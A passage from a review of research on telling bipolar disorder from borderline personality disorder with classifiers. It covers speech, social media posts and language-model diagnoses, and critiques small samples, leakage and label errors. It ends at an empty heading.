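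One Korean study in the review followed 135 patients and predicted depression, mania and hypomania over the next three days with AUCs of 0.95 to 0.98. But when members of the same group tried to predict depressive episodes a week ahead in patients with either bipolar disorder or depression alone, the AUC was below 0.6. Kutcher and colleagues also warn that 60% of the studies had 50 participants or fewer, and that researchers rarely modelled missing data even though it was probably informative.

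These scores don't show how well a program would diagnose someone. A program that monitors a known patient can compare their sleep this week with their sleep last month, and may legitimately use their earlier data in training. A diagnostic program has to compare a new person with other people, whose sleep differs for many reasons. Someone who normally sleeps eight hours and suddenly sleeps four may be entering a manic episode, but someone who has always slept six hours may just need less sleep.

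Several of the studies that compare diagnoses try to distinguish bipolar disorder from depression without mania. *Using Digital Phenotyping to Discriminate Unipolar Depression and Bipolar Disorder* (2025), a systematic review, includes one that did so from phone location data with an AUC of 0.75. Other studies compare bipolar patients with healthy people. *Machine‐learning classification of bipolar disorder* (2026), which adds core body temperature to sleep measures, cites several earlier classifiers that made this comparison using movement data.

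A classifier trained only on bipolar patients and healthy people may respond to any departure from an ordinary routine. In the Oxford recordings, the borderline group's nights started much later than the healthy group's, while the bipolar group's started only slightly later. A classifier that treated late nights as a sign of bipolar disorder would therefore flag borderline patients more often than bipolar ones.

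The mix of bipolar types also matters. Of the 31 bipolar participants in the 2019 movement study, 23 had type I, although type II is harder to distinguish from borderline personality disorder. *Frequency analysis of mood, sleep, and alcohol and nicotine use* (2026) found that average irritability and hours of sleep differed between the two types in a study of 40 Norwegian patients who were in their first phase of treatment and rated their moods daily for up to six months. A classifier whose bipolar training examples are mostly type I may therefore do worse on people with type II, for whom a second opinion would be most useful.

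## Classifying people from speech and writing

Speech changes with mood. People in a manic episode often talk fast and are hard to interrupt, while depressed people may speak slowly and quietly and pause before they answer. Recordings can capture these changes without self-ratings from the patient. Researchers have trained classifiers on recorded conversations and on social media posts by people who say they have a diagnosis.

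### Fifty conversations about a phone app

Halfway through the AMoSS study, two clinicians and two psychology graduates interviewed 62 participants about the mood app, the wearable devices and possible improvements. In *Learning to Detect Bipolar Disorder and Borderline Personality Disorder*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on 50 of these interviews, chosen at random: 21 with people who had bipolar disorder, 17 with people who had borderline personality disorder and 12 with healthy volunteers. Because the interviews were not about symptoms, the classifiers could not simply pick up the answers that had led to the diagnosis. This is an advantage over the Sydney questionnaires, which had criterion contamination.

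The researchers measured 58 features of the conversation as it went along:

- 28 linguistic features, such as sentence length, variety of vocabulary, and the use of pronouns, swear words, fillers such as "you know" and absolute words such as "always"
- 11 dialogue features, such as speaking speed, pauses, interruptions and the time taken to respond
- 19 content features, such as words about anxiety, family or risk, and scores for optimism and distress

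The simplest measure of vocabulary divides the number of different words by the total number of words. "I know, I know, I forgot" has three different words out of six, which gives 0.5. The ratio falls the longer someone talks, because common words repeat, so the researchers used versions that depend less on length. One averages the ratio over a window that slides along the text.

Interviews vary in length, but logistic regression needs the same list of features for everyone. The researchers therefore treated each interview as a path and summarised it by its signature, as Perez Arribas and colleagues had done with mood ratings. They kept the first three levels of the signature. One feature they often selected to distinguish the two disorders combines two vocabulary measures with sentence length, and a clinician would struggle to interpret it.

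Three levels of the linguistic measurements give 28 + 28² + 28³ = 22,764 features, and the other two kinds of measurement bring the total to over 31,000. The researchers kept only features whose correlation with scores on the IPDE, the personality disorder interview, had a p-value below 0.001. If no feature were related to the scores, an average of about 31 would still pass by chance.

They tested the classifiers by leaving one person out at a time, and selected the features again in each round. Nobody's own data therefore influenced the features used to score them, which avoids the leakage that probably affected the 2021 Sydney study. These are the AUCs:

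| Input | Bipolar and borderline | Healthy and bipolar | Healthy and borderline |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the participant's features | 0.817 | 0.810 | 0.733 |
| Linguistic features only | 0.763 | 0.768 | 0.733 |
| All except linguistic features | 0.669 | 0.625 | 0.578 |
| Content features only | 0.550 | 0.442 | 0.429 |
| Interviewer's speech only | 0.231 | 0.304 | 0.473 |

The linguistic features contributed most to the classifier's performance. How much performance drops without them is hard to measure exactly, because no other feature passed the 0.001 threshold and the researchers had to relax it to 0.005. Content features alone performed close to chance, perhaps because everyone was answering similar questions about the same app.

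Borderline patients were hardest to distinguish from healthy volunteers, which is odd because the mood ratings had separated those two groups best. Wang and colleagues suggest that the small number of people and uneven recording quality contributed.

### The margin of error

A widely used formula, due to Hanley and McNeil, estimates the standard error of an AUC, here called A, from the sizes of the two groups:

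SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₁ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₂ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₁n₂)

where Q₁ = A / (2 − A) and Q₂ = 2A² / (1 + A). With A = 0.817, n₁ = 21 and n₂ = 17, the standard error is about 0.069, and the 95% interval runs from roughly 0.68 to 0.95. At the lower end, the classifier would rank about one pair of patients in three the wrong way round. At the upper end, it would do so for one pair in twenty.

For borderline patients and healthy volunteers, the interval is about 0.55 to 0.92. It overlaps so much with the first interval that the study does not show which comparison is easier. The formula also assumes that the classifier is final and that the patients are typical of those it will later be used on. Neither assumption holds here, so the real uncertainty is greater.

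### How a classifier can score below chance

A classifier using the interviewer's speech had an AUC of 0.231 for distinguishing bipolar disorder from borderline personality disorder, so it ranked 77% of pairs the wrong way round. Wang and colleagues point out that the interviewers were not assessing anyone's mental state, and that several people conducted the interviews. This would explain an AUC near 0.5, but 0.231 is about 0.27 below that, and in groups of this size chance typically moves a useless classifier's AUC by only about 0.1 in either direction.

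The likely cause is the leave-one-out test. If the features contain no information, the classifier relies on how common each disorder is in its training data. When researchers leave out a borderline patient, 16 of the other 37 patients have borderline personality disorder, so the patient's borderline score is 16/37, or 0.43. When they leave out a bipolar patient, the score is 17/37, or 0.46. Every bipolar patient then has a higher borderline score than every borderline patient, so the AUC is 0.

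Useless features can have the same effect. Suppose interviewers speak at the same average speed to both groups. Leaving out a borderline patient whose interviewer spoke fast slightly lowers the average for the remaining borderline patients. Fast interviewer speech then looks like a sign of bipolar disorder, and the classifier mislabels the patient who was left out. If the interviewer spoke slowly, the average rises and the classifier is wrong again. With many features, random variation partly hides this effect, so the AUC can be anywhere from 0 to 0.5 or a little above.

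Reversing the classifier's answers would give an AUC of 0.769 on these 38 people, but it would not help with a new patient, whose data were never removed from the training averages. The effect also tends to lower the scores of classifiers that have learned a real pattern, so it does not suggest that 0.817 is too high. Because of this effect, 0.5 is the wrong benchmark for a small leave-one-out test. Researchers can get a better benchmark by randomly shuffling the diagnoses many times and repeating the whole procedure, including feature selection, each time.

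### Other explanations for the Oxford result

The researchers used the IPDE to help confirm the diagnoses and then to select the features. The median score was 16 in the borderline group, 2 in the bipolar group and 0 among the healthy volunteers, so selecting features by this score is almost the same as selecting them by diagnosis. That is legitimate within the training data, but if an interviewer wrongly gave someone a high score, the mistake could affect both that person's label and the choice of features. The classifier's agreement with the diagnosis is therefore not independent support for the IPDE.

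*Objective Assessment of Social Skills Using Automated Language Analysis* (Voleti, Woolridge and colleagues, 2019) has a more serious version of this problem. The researchers recorded 44 people with bipolar I disorder and 43 with schizophrenia or schizoaffective disorder in role-plays, such as asking a landlord to fix a leak. They chose the 25 of 73 language features that best predicted a social skills score, using data from the whole sample, then tested classifiers on the same people. They acknowledge that this may have made the results too optimistic, because the score is related to the diagnosis. The best AUC for telling the two patient groups apart was 0.83, but logistic regression with the same 25 features reached only 0.70.

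The Oxford groups also differed in sex and age, both of which affect how people talk. Only one of the 17 borderline patients was a man, compared with seven of the 21 bipolar patients. Predicting the diagnosis from sex alone would give an AUC of 0.64. The median age was 34 in the borderline group and 44 in the bipolar group.

Most of the bipolar patients were in a stable mood at the time, while the borderline patients still had symptoms. Many of the bipolar patients had also taken part in an earlier study, so they may have had different things to say about an app. With 38 patients, researchers cannot adjust for all of these differences at once.

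### The same recordings, without the words

Wang, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Modelling Paralinguistic Properties in Conversational Speech to Detect Bipolar Disorder*, reanalysed the same 50 recordings but ignored what people said. They measured pitch, loudness, rhythm and voice quality, including jitter, the small irregularities in pitch from one vibration of the vocal cords to the next. They combined these measures with turn-taking, and used signatures and leave-one-out testing as before.

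| Comparison | Words and turn-taking (2020) | Voice and turn-taking (2021) |
|---|---|---|
| Bipolar and borderline | 0.817 | 0.716 |
| Healthy and bipolar | 0.810 | 0.738 |
| Healthy and borderline | 0.733 | 0.841 |

The comparison that was hardest in 2020 was the easiest in 2021. This could be because borderline personality disorder affects the voice more than word choice, but the groups were so small that it could also be chance.

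The 2021 figures come from the best of nine combinations of methods. Choosing a combination by its test score overstates how well it would work on new people. For distinguishing bipolar from borderline patients, the nine AUCs ranged from 0.543 to 0.716, and simple statistics such as averages reached 0.686, almost as high as signatures did. The interviewer's speech again produced a score far below chance, this time 0.100 for distinguishing healthy volunteers from borderline patients.

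Recording conditions were another difficulty. Interviews in a room had much more background noise and distortion than those by phone, and eight of the 17 borderline patients were interviewed by phone, compared with seven of the 21 bipolar patients. Wang and colleagues adjusted each person's features relative to that person's own average and removed one feature that behaved differently in the two settings. They planned to record more people, several times each, in two places.

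### Speech studies in 2025 and 2026

Newer speech studies include bipolar disorder but rarely borderline personality disorder. The 2025 scoping review *Speech analysis and speech emotion recognition in mental disease* covers twelve studies, none of them on borderline personality disorder.

The strongest recent result is from a Japanese study, *Machine Learning Classification of Bipolar Disorder Across Mood States* (Yamaguchi, Kano and colleagues, 2026), which recorded 61 bipolar patients and 99 healthy volunteers over seven years. Participants talked freely, described pictures and told a well-known story. The researchers used standard microphones in quiet rooms and left out features that depend heavily on volume. The classifier distinguished bipolar patients from healthy people with an AUC of 0.916 (95% interval 0.854 to 0.958).

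Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the voice mattered more than the words, because 96% to 98% of the statistically significant features were acoustic. But 94% of the features they started with (3,473 of 3,684) were acoustic, so a random draw would have given nearly the same share. The result therefore does not conflict with the Oxford finding that linguistic features contributed most.

Telling one mood state from another was harder. Using shuffled labels as the benchmark, the researchers could distinguish depressed patients from those in a stable mood (AUC 0.760), but could not reliably distinguish patients with manic or mixed symptoms from either group. Patients in a stable mood still sounded different from healthy people, though the researchers could not fully separate this difference from the effects of antipsychotic drugs. The study included no other psychiatric disorders, and the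 researchers call for comparisons with them next.

Earlier work suggests that classifiers' performance depends heavily on the comparison group. Zaher, Ahrens and colleagues (2026), in *Speech and Language Markers of Bipolar Disorder*, reviewed 43 speech studies. Two of these, by Faurholt-Jepsen's group, analysed phone calls from 121 bipolar patients. The AUC was 0.79 for distinguishing bipolar patients from healthy people, but only 0.58 for distinguishing them from people with depression without mania. Zaher and colleagues found few attempts to replicate results and judged the evidence insufficient for clinical uses such as predicting relapse. Lai, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Speech analysis for differentiating bipolar disorder and major depressive disorder*, try to distinguish bipolar disorder from depression, the harder task, in patients who are between episodes.

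### How researchers label social media users

Fifty interviews took years to collect and transcribe. Researchers can gather posts from thousands of social media users at little cost, but without a clinician's diagnosis for each user, so they rely on diagnoses that users report themselves.

Researchers first search for a phrase such as "I was diagnosed with bipolar". Some matches are jokes or figures of speech. Coppersmith, Dredze and colleagues (2015) give the example "The weather in Maryland is totally bipolar" in *From ADHD to SAD*, and one of them read every match to remove such cases. *Understanding who uses Reddit* (2021), which identified about 21,000 accounts, also excluded people who had diagnosed themselves and posts about somebody else's diagnosis. For *Understanding the Sociocultural Dimensions of Mental Health Discourse in Arabic-Language X Communities* (2026), researchers instructed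 a language model to mark a post as personal disclosure if the user's profile named a condition, whatever the post was about.

Researchers then usually delete the posts that would reveal the diagnosis and choose a comparison group. Sekulić, Gjurković and Šnajder (2018) did this in *Not Just Depressed* for Reddit, a site made up of forums called subreddits. They found 4,619 users who reported a bipolar diagnosis and deleted those users' comments in bipolar forums and the general mental health forum, along with any comment containing "bipolar" or "BP". After the deletions, 3,488 users still had at least 1,000 words each.

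The 3,931 control users came from forums that the bipolar users often visited. The researchers wanted a mentally healthy control group, so they removed controls who had written more than 1,000 words in mental health forums. They did not apply this limit to bipolar users, so they kept a bipolar user who wrote at length about panic attacks in an anxiety forum, along with those comments, but dropped a control user who did the same. A classifier could use this difference to tell the groups apart without learning anything about bipolar disorder.

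Sekulić and colleagues checked 250 of the bipolar users and found that all had reported a diagnosis, but this check could not show whether the diagnoses were correct. In Zimmerman's Rhode Island study, interviews failed to confirm more than half of self-reported bipolar diagnoses, and unconfirmed reports were especially common among borderline patients. Reddit users may differ from these patients, but some people in a "bipolar" data set probably have borderline personality disorder instead.

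### Results for bipolar and borderline users

The best Reddit classifier, a random forest, classified 86.9% of users correctly, compared with 52.9% for always choosing the larger group. Word counts alone did as well as all the features together. The bipolar users wrote "I" more often (5.8% of words, compared with 3.4%) and used more words about health, feelings and anxiety. Their use of emotional words also varied more from month to month, which fits a disorder with mood episodes but would also fit borderline personality disorder.

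The researchers also trained classifiers on comments about one topic at a time:

| Topic | Always choosing the larger group | Best classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Sex and relationships | 51.3% | 80.1% |
| AskReddit and other general forums | 60.6% | 85.6% |
| Animals | 69.3% | 80.7% |
| Sports | 83.2% | 83.7% |
| Politics | 88.0% | 88.2% |

The classifier was barely better than the constant guess in politics and sports groups, and its advantage was greatest in groups where people talk about their lives. The politics and sports groups had few bipolar users, which left little room for improvement. Still, the classifier should have gained more there if bipolar disorder changed people's writing style regardless of the subject.

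Borderline personality disorder appears much less often than bipolar disorder in such data sets. *SMHD* (Cohan, Soldaini and colleagues, 2018) covers Reddit users with nine conditions, including 6,434 with bipolar disorder, but has no borderline group. The clearest equivalent that includes borderline personality disorder is Coppersmith and colleagues' Twitter study, which had 101 users who reported a borderline diagnosis and 188 who reported a bipolar one. The researchers matched each user with a control of similar age and gender, both estimated from the user's writing.

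Their classifier learned which sequences of letters, spaces and punctuation were typical of each group, and used them to classify each tweet. A user's score combined the overall share of tweets classified as typical of the condition with the highest share in any run of 50 tweets, in case symptoms came and went. At a threshold that wrongly flagged 10% of controls, the paper reports a "precision" of 58% for borderline personality disorder and 63% for bipolar disorder.

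The figures that Coppersmith and colleagues call precision are probably sensitivities. Precision normally means the share of flagged people who have the condition, and guessing would give 50% when the groups are the same size. The 48% reported for depression would then be worse than guessing, yet the paper says that every classifier beat chance. If the figures are sensitivities, the borderline classifier correctly flagged 58% of borderline users and wrongly flagged 10% of controls.

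The researchers checked how closely their models for the ten conditions agreed when scoring the same million tweets. Bipolar disorder grouped with depression, anxiety, eating disorders and post-traumatic stress, while borderline personality disorder stood apart. However, the two groups used word categories similarly, and this comparison did not match people for age or gender. The grouping suggests a difference worth testing, but the researchers did not train a classifier to choose between bipolar and borderline users, so they did not show that one could use it.

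### What the classifier may learn instead of illness

A person who has just received a diagnosis reads about it, starts treatment and joins new forums. In *Linguistic trajectories of bipolar disorder on social media*, Plank and Zlomuzica (2025) followed this change in 9,164 Reddit users who reported having bipolar disorder, and compared them with 6,173 who reported depression and 45,117 others. A language model extracted the time of diagnosis from posts such as "I was diagnosed last year", and the dates were right in 75% of the cases checked.

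In the six months after diagnosis, the bipolar users talked more about bipolar disorder than before, by 1.08 standard deviations. Talk of antipsychotic drugs rose by 0.93, psychotherapists by 0.81 and physicians by 0.74. Talk of borderline personality disorder rose by 1.04, almost as much as talk of bipolar disorder. The method scores posts by how close their meaning is to a topic, so a post about one disorder probably counts partly towards the other. A classifier trained on such posts could easily confuse the two disorders.

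These changes are good evidence that most users had contact with psychiatric care, but weaker evidence about which disorder they had, because someone with a mistaken diagnosis would also talk about the diagnosis, the drugs and the doctors. Plank and Zlomuzica go further and argue that the changes match the clinical picture so well that the users must really have bipolar disorder.

Writing style was less distinctive. Compared with other users, users with bipolar disorder began to write longer posts and use more personal pronouns, but so did users with depression. Most of these changes were no longer significant once the researchers controlled for the subject of the posts. Plank and Zlomuzica object that this adjustment removes too much, since people who feel worse also write more about their symptoms. Their objection is fair, but it means researchers cannot tell from these data a change of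 style from a change of subject.

This makes a high score hard to interpret for undiagnosed people, the ones a screening program is meant to find. They may have the illness without having the prescriptions, visiting the forums or using the vocabulary that often follow a diagnosis. The people labelled bipolar also differ in having all told strangers about a diagnosis, and they may be more open about their lives in general. Patients who never mention their illness online are missing from the training data, or may even be among the controls.

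### A test on patients

Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues (2019), in *Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media*, tested whether classifiers built on such labels work for patients. Their study concerned schizophrenia, not bipolar disorder or borderline personality disorder. They trained three classifiers on Twitter users, each with a different substitute for a clinical diagnosis:

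- following a schizophrenia support organisation's account
- reporting a diagnosis
- reporting a diagnosis that two psychiatrists judged genuine after reading the surrounding posts

The researchers trained a fourth classifier on posts by patients whose schizophrenia had been confirmed by clinicians through examination and structured interview. They then tested all four classifiers on 20 other patients and 9 healthy people.

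| Training label | AUC in cross-validation | AUC on patients |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the organisation | 0.95 | 0.20 |
| Reported a diagnosis | 0.80 | 0.38 |
| Report judged genuine | 0.85 | 0.51 |
| Clinical diagnosis | 0.76 | 0.82 |

The classifier that scored highest in cross-validation scored lowest on patients, at 0.20. Leave-one-out testing cannot explain this low score, because the test group was separate. The classifier had learned to associate words such as "stigma" and "mental health" with schizophrenia. That association makes sense for followers of a support organisation, who include carers and campaigners, but the patients seldom used those words. One healthy person was flagged partly for casual remarks about being "mentally ill". The classifier trained on psychiatrist-checked reports missed a patient who wrote mostly about travel and hobbies.

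The results are imprecise because they come from only 29 people. The Hanley–McNeil formula gives a confidence interval for the AUC of about 0.15 to 0.61 for the classifier trained on reported diagnoses, and 0.67 to 0.97 for the one trained on patients. The difference between the two classifiers is still large.

The labels may not be the only cause of that gap. The three failed classifiers were trained on public tweets, but 99% of the patient study's posts came from Facebook, often from private accounts. The classifier trained on patients had the advantage of being trained and tested on posts from the same source. Ernala and colleagues considered the platforms equivalent because the average meaning of the words was similar, scoring 0.98 for patients and 0.84 for healthy people, where 1 is identical. But the followers' tweets scored 0.91 against the patients' posts on a similar measure, and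 the classifier trained on those tweets failed completely. A score of 0.84 is therefore weak evidence that the platforms are equivalent.

A fairer test of the labels would keep the platform the same, but anyone using a Twitter classifier in a clinic would face all these differences at once. Neither Sekulić and colleagues nor Coppersmith and colleagues tested their classifiers on clinical patients, so the 86.9% for bipolar disorder is comparable to the middle column of the table, not the last.

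### The case for population research

Plank and Zlomuzica defend social media data as a complement to clinical studies. The data cover the everyday lives of thousands of people over years, at a scale no clinic could match. Occasional false reports of a diagnosis also do less harm when researchers compare groups than when they judge one person.

Errors that follow a pattern can still mislead. Plank and Zlomuzica found that users' talk about bipolar disorder rose and fell in a 12-month cycle after diagnosis, and linked this to the seasons. The dating method could produce the same cycle. If someone writes "I was diagnosed two years ago", the program places the diagnosis exactly 24 months before that post, which is itself about bipolar disorder. Such posts would pile up at 12, 24 and 36 months in users with bipolar disorder or depression, where the cycle appeared, but not in the comparison group,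 whose dates were random. By calendar month, which does not depend on the diagnosis date, the seasonal rise among users with bipolar disorder was very small, at less than 0.05 standard deviations in October and November.

Population studies also need to check their tools on the posts they want to analyse. *Population-Level Profiling of DSM-5 Depressive Symptom Language Among Twitter Users* (2026) describes a symptom classifier that scored about 0.9 on its own test data but also labelled sports banter as depressive symptoms with high confidence. The paper also reports that its sample over-represents very active users who disclose a diagnosis publicly.

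Ernala and colleagues propose that patients donate their social media posts along with their clinical records, and that researchers work with clinicians from the start. To help distinguish bipolar disorder from borderline personality disorder, such a project would have to recruit patients with each disorder from the same clinics and include patients who have both.

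## Language models that judge a patient's account

A general-purpose language model can suggest a diagnosis without training on labelled patients. A user gives it a personal history, an interview transcript or, with some models, a video, and it returns the name of a disorder with reasons. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Mental Health*, a scoping review, covers 41 studies. In 31 of them, researchers had a model diagnose directly from such material, usually without extra training.

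A language model learns to predict text, so it learns about borderline personality disorder from manuals and research papers as well as forum posts and casual remarks. This avoids some earlier problems, since a model that never trained on the Oxford interviews cannot have learned the habits of the people in them. Researchers still need reliably diagnosed patients to test the model, and label errors and small samples affect these tests as much as any others.

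A language model's threshold is also harder to see than a trained classifier's. Researchers can look up the classifier's score for a patient and move the cut-off, but a language model that outputs "borderline" gives no score unless someone asks for one or reads it from the model's internal probabilities.

### Exam questions and textbook cases

Written cases are the easiest test. *Large Language Model–Powered Diagnostic Co-Pilot (“CapyEngine”) for Mental Disorders* used 35 questions from American licensing exams in medicine and psychology. Each case was 25 to 200 words long and gave the person's age, sex, main symptoms and their duration.

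An exam writer who mentions "six days of high spirits with little need for sleep" has already selected most of the details needed for a diagnosis. A real patient might say only that she has been all over the place since March, so someone has to ask about sleep, find out how long each mood lasted and decide which details matter. The model may also have been trained on published exam questions and their answers.

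*PsychBench* (2025) similarly argues that exams and simulated data require little in-depth analysis. Its own test supplies a history of the illness and psychiatric examination results, so a clinician has still gathered the facts. *PsychiatryBench* (2025) draws on textbooks and expert-validated cases. Such tests can show that a model knows the criteria, but doctors also do well on clear written cases. In Boberg's survey, 94% of their answers on the bipolar case were correct. *Ask Before You Diagnose* (2026) instead proposes a sequential test for psychiatry.

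### Seven life stories from a Polish hospital

*Patterns vs. Patients* (Drożdż, Dudzic and colleagues, 2025) used raw interviews with seven people chosen from a larger project: three with borderline personality disorder, three with narcissistic personality disorder and one healthy volunteer. Each had talked about their life in Polish for 50 to 70 minutes. The diagnostic labels are better than most in this field because the patients had received their diagnosis as outpatients and had it confirmed in hospital, and two psychiatrists and two psychologists agreed on each one.

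Three psychiatrists and three psychotherapists, with an average of 18.5 years' experience, read the transcripts without knowing the diagnoses. So did 16 models or model versions, three times each. They were Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, four settings of GPT-5, and seven open models from the Gemma, Llama, DeepSeek and Qwen families. Newer models have since replaced the leading ones. Both clinicians and models had to name a personality disorder or "no disorder", rate its severity from 0 to 3, state their certainty and give reasons.

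The paper reports the diagnoses mainly as F1 scores, which combine precision (the share of flagged people who have the condition) with sensitivity, here called recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if both shares are high. For borderline, the models had a precision of 72.7% and a recall of 97.9%, which gives an F1 of 83.4 on a scale of 0 to 100. The professionals had a precision of 100% and a recall of 66.7%, which gives 80.0. The two scores are close, but the mistakes behind them are opposite, as the counts implied by the published percentages show:

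| | Models | Professionals |
|---|---|---|
| Borderline accounts identified | 141 of 144 | 10 of 15 |
| Other accounts called borderline | 53 of 192 | 0 of 20 |
| Narcissistic accounts identified | 5 of 144 | 5 of 15 |
| Healthy account identified | 42 of 48 | 3 of 5 |
| All correct diagnoses | 188 of 336 (56%) | 18 of 35 (51%) |

The last column covers five people because one professional declined to give definite diagnoses. The models rarely missed borderline personality disorder, partly because they diagnosed it often. Answering "borderline" for all seven accounts would have given an F1 of 60. For narcissistic personality disorder, the F1 was 6.7 for the models and 50.0 for the professionals.

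In the paper's headline comparison, the two best models, both Gemini Pro, scored 65.48%, while the professionals averaged 43.57%. These figures average the diagnosis and severity scores. The researchers singled out the Gemini Pro models after seeing the results of all 16 models. Across all the models, the lead over the professionals in diagnosis was only about five percentage points.

Twelve of the 16 models scored 12 out of 21 on diagnosis. A model gets that score if it always diagnoses the borderline and healthy accounts correctly and the narcissistic ones incorrectly. Gemini 3 Pro scored 15, and its lead over most other models comes from one narcissistic patient, whom it identified in all three runs.

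Seven accounts are too few to estimate how accurate any model is. Running a model three times on the same account measures its consistency but adds no patients. A model that recognised only 37% of borderline patients would still get three out of three right about one time in twenty. The study included only one healthy volunteer, so it provides almost no information about how often models diagnose healthy people with a disorder.

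Drożdż and colleagues defend the small number on the grounds that each case took the professionals about five hours. The professionals were also at a disadvantage because they could not see or question the patients, and their agreement was very low (kappa 0.11). The result is good evidence that some 2025 models could draw sensible conclusions from long, disordered life stories in Polish, but only weak evidence that they diagnose better than clinicians.

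Drożdż and colleagues suggest that the models missed narcissism because developers train them to be agreeable, which discourages them from calling a narrator a narcissist. As evidence that the models could recognise the problem, the researchers point out that the models rated its severity correctly in 41% of runs, compared with 22% for the professionals. But a model can rate severity correctly without recognising which disorder someone has. The large amount of writing about borderline, which the researchers also mention, could also explain why the models missed narcissism.

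Nobody in the study had bipolar disorder, and the prompt asked for a personality disorder, so the results do not show whether these models can distinguish bipolar disorder from borderline personality disorder. The models still diagnosed borderline personality disorder in 28% of runs on accounts by people who did not have it. This is a concern because they could make the same error with a bipolar patient's account of broken relationships and sudden changes. A fair test would include bipolar patients and let the model name any disorder, several or none.

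### When the answer depends on the model

Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, measured how much ratings of depression depend on the choice of model and prompt, which a study of one model with one prompt cannot show. The study used 189 English interviews conducted by an animated interviewer that a person controlled from another room. Each participant first filled in the PHQ-8, a depression questionnaire scored from 0 to 24, where 10 or more is a positive screen.

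Lin combined 11 open models with different ways of using them:

- five instructions, such as rating the person as an experienced psychiatrist would, or counting only symptoms the person explicitly mentioned
- either the participant's words alone or the whole conversation
- answers as digits, as letters, or as letters in reverse order
- eight symptom ratings added together, or one overall rating
- two rules for turning the model's probabilities into a score

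This produced 880 combinations, which Lin calls raters. To see how much of the variation in scores came from the patients, Lin divided the variance into parts. Suppose two models rate two patients:

| | Patient 1 | Patient 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 8 |
| Model B | 12 | 16 |

The four scores have a variance of 20. The difference between the patients accounts for 4 of this (20%), and the difference between the models for 16 (80%). Both models rank patient 2 higher, so their AUCs would be equal. But at a threshold of 10, model A flags neither patient and model B flags both.

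In the real data, stable differences between participants explained 10.5% of the variance in summed symptom scores, and the choice of model explained 30.0%. Another 15.8% arose because the answer format shifted some models' scores more than others. Counting every component that involves the participant raises the participants' share to only 31%.

Two of the models, in their typical configurations, had AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80. Among 100 people like the participants, 30 of whom would screen positive on the questionnaire, the first model would flag 24 people, eight of them wrongly, and miss 14 of the 30. The second would flag 80, 51 of them wrongly, and miss one. Reversing the answer letters, so that A meant "nearly every day" instead of "not at all", typically changed the share of people flagged by 21 percentage points.

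Among raters with an AUC of at least 0.70, two chosen at random disagreed on 40% of participants. Most of this disagreement came from differences in how readily they flagged participants, which researchers can partly correct. After Lin adjusted each rater's threshold using 40 participants with known questionnaire scores, accuracy on the remaining participants rose from 61% to 75% and disagreement fell to 20%. The remaining disagreement is harder to remove because the raters also ranked participants differently. The main pattern held in 86 new interviews from the same laboratory.

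The exact percentages depend on which models and prompts Lin included. All 11 models were small by current standards, with at most 21 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model), and they answered without reasoning first. The larger models ranked people better, and their decisions varied less with the prompt. Lin acknowledges that the leading models may behave differently. No clinicians rated the transcripts, so the study does not show that models disagree more than clinicians do.

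The problem with depression scores can also arise whenever a model turns a long account into a category, such as bipolar disorder or borderline personality disorder. Two patients with similar histories could get different diagnoses because they used different chatbots, and a patient's diagnosis could change after a software update. Lin recommends treating the system as a new instrument, and testing it again, after any change of model, wording or transcription. For these disorders, researchers could give several models the same accounts, vary the wording, and report how often the diagnosis changes and how often it is right.

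The models' ratings also correlated with symptoms of post-traumatic stress about as strongly as with symptoms of depression. Scores on the two questionnaires were strongly correlated (0.84), so the study cannot show whether the models confused the conditions or the participants had both. A model that mainly detects distress would be little help in distinguishing bipolar disorder from borderline personality disorder, since people with either may be very distressed.

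### Explanations that sound right

A trained classifier gives a score, while a language model can also explain its diagnosis in a fluent paragraph about abandonment, identity and unstable relationships. The explanation helps a clinician if it points to passages in the patient's account that the clinician can check, but it can also make a wrong diagnosis look well founded.

In the Polish study, the professionals rated 19% of their diagnoses as "guessing", the lowest confidence rating, which the models never used. Some professionals cut their explanations short because they had too little information, whereas every model wrote long, confident ones. The models' confidence was of some use as a guide to accuracy, since the two Gemini Pro models were both the most certain and the most accurate. But models that were wrong about nearly all the narcissistic accounts should have chosen the lowest rating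 at least sometimes.

The quality of a model's explanation can also be a poor guide to whether its diagnosis is correct. Llama 3.3 70B tied for third place even though its explanations contained bad grammar and words that do not exist in Polish. The answer template put the diagnosis before the reasons, so an explanation may justify an answer already given rather than describe how the model reached it.

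Consistent scores can mislead in the same way. Lin found that raters whose eight symptom scores agreed more closely with one another were no more accurate (correlation 0.02). A model's scores can agree because they all reflect one overall assessment of the person, which may be wrong. Agreement between a rater's answers to differently worded prompts was more closely related to accuracy (correlation 0.71).

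*Computational Phenomenology of Borderline Personality Disorder* (Moskalewicz, Sterna and colleagues, 2026) studied how language models interpret patients' accounts, without asking for a diagnosis. The researchers gave three models interviews with 24 inpatients with borderline personality disorder and asked for the main themes in how the patients experienced themselves and time. They also gave the models the diagnosis, their own review of the subject, and instructions to imitate one of the researchers. Four experts then rated the results from 1 to 5 on qualities such as credibility and grounding in the interviews.

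| Analysis | Length in words | Human themes covered | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | 2,031 | | 4.56 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 681 | 5 of 12 (42%) | 4.21 |
| Claude 4 Opus | 412 | 7 of 12 (58%) | 3.68 |
| GPT-4o | 220 | 0 of 12 | 2.65 |

The ratings rose with the length of the analysis, not with its overlap with the human themes. Gemini's analysis covered fewer of those themes than Claude's but got a higher rating. Two of the experts did not know that any analysis came from a model, and they praised Gemini's for "descriptions beyond surface-level". Length itself may not be the reason, because a longer analysis can also contain more of value, and four analyses are too few to separate length from quality. The other two experts had written the human analysis, which probably raised its rating.

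A model with low overlap was not necessarily wrong. Each model found one theme that the researchers had missed but accepted after checking the interviews. The 0% for GPT-4o also comes from a strict count, and a looser measure, which accepted a theme if more than half of its meaning matched, gave 0.21 for GPT-4o, 0.27 for Gemini and 0.28 for Claude, where 1 would be complete overlap. Different readers can find different, defensible themes in the same interviews, so a convincing interpretation is weak evidence for a particular diagnosis.

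### Turning the manual into rules

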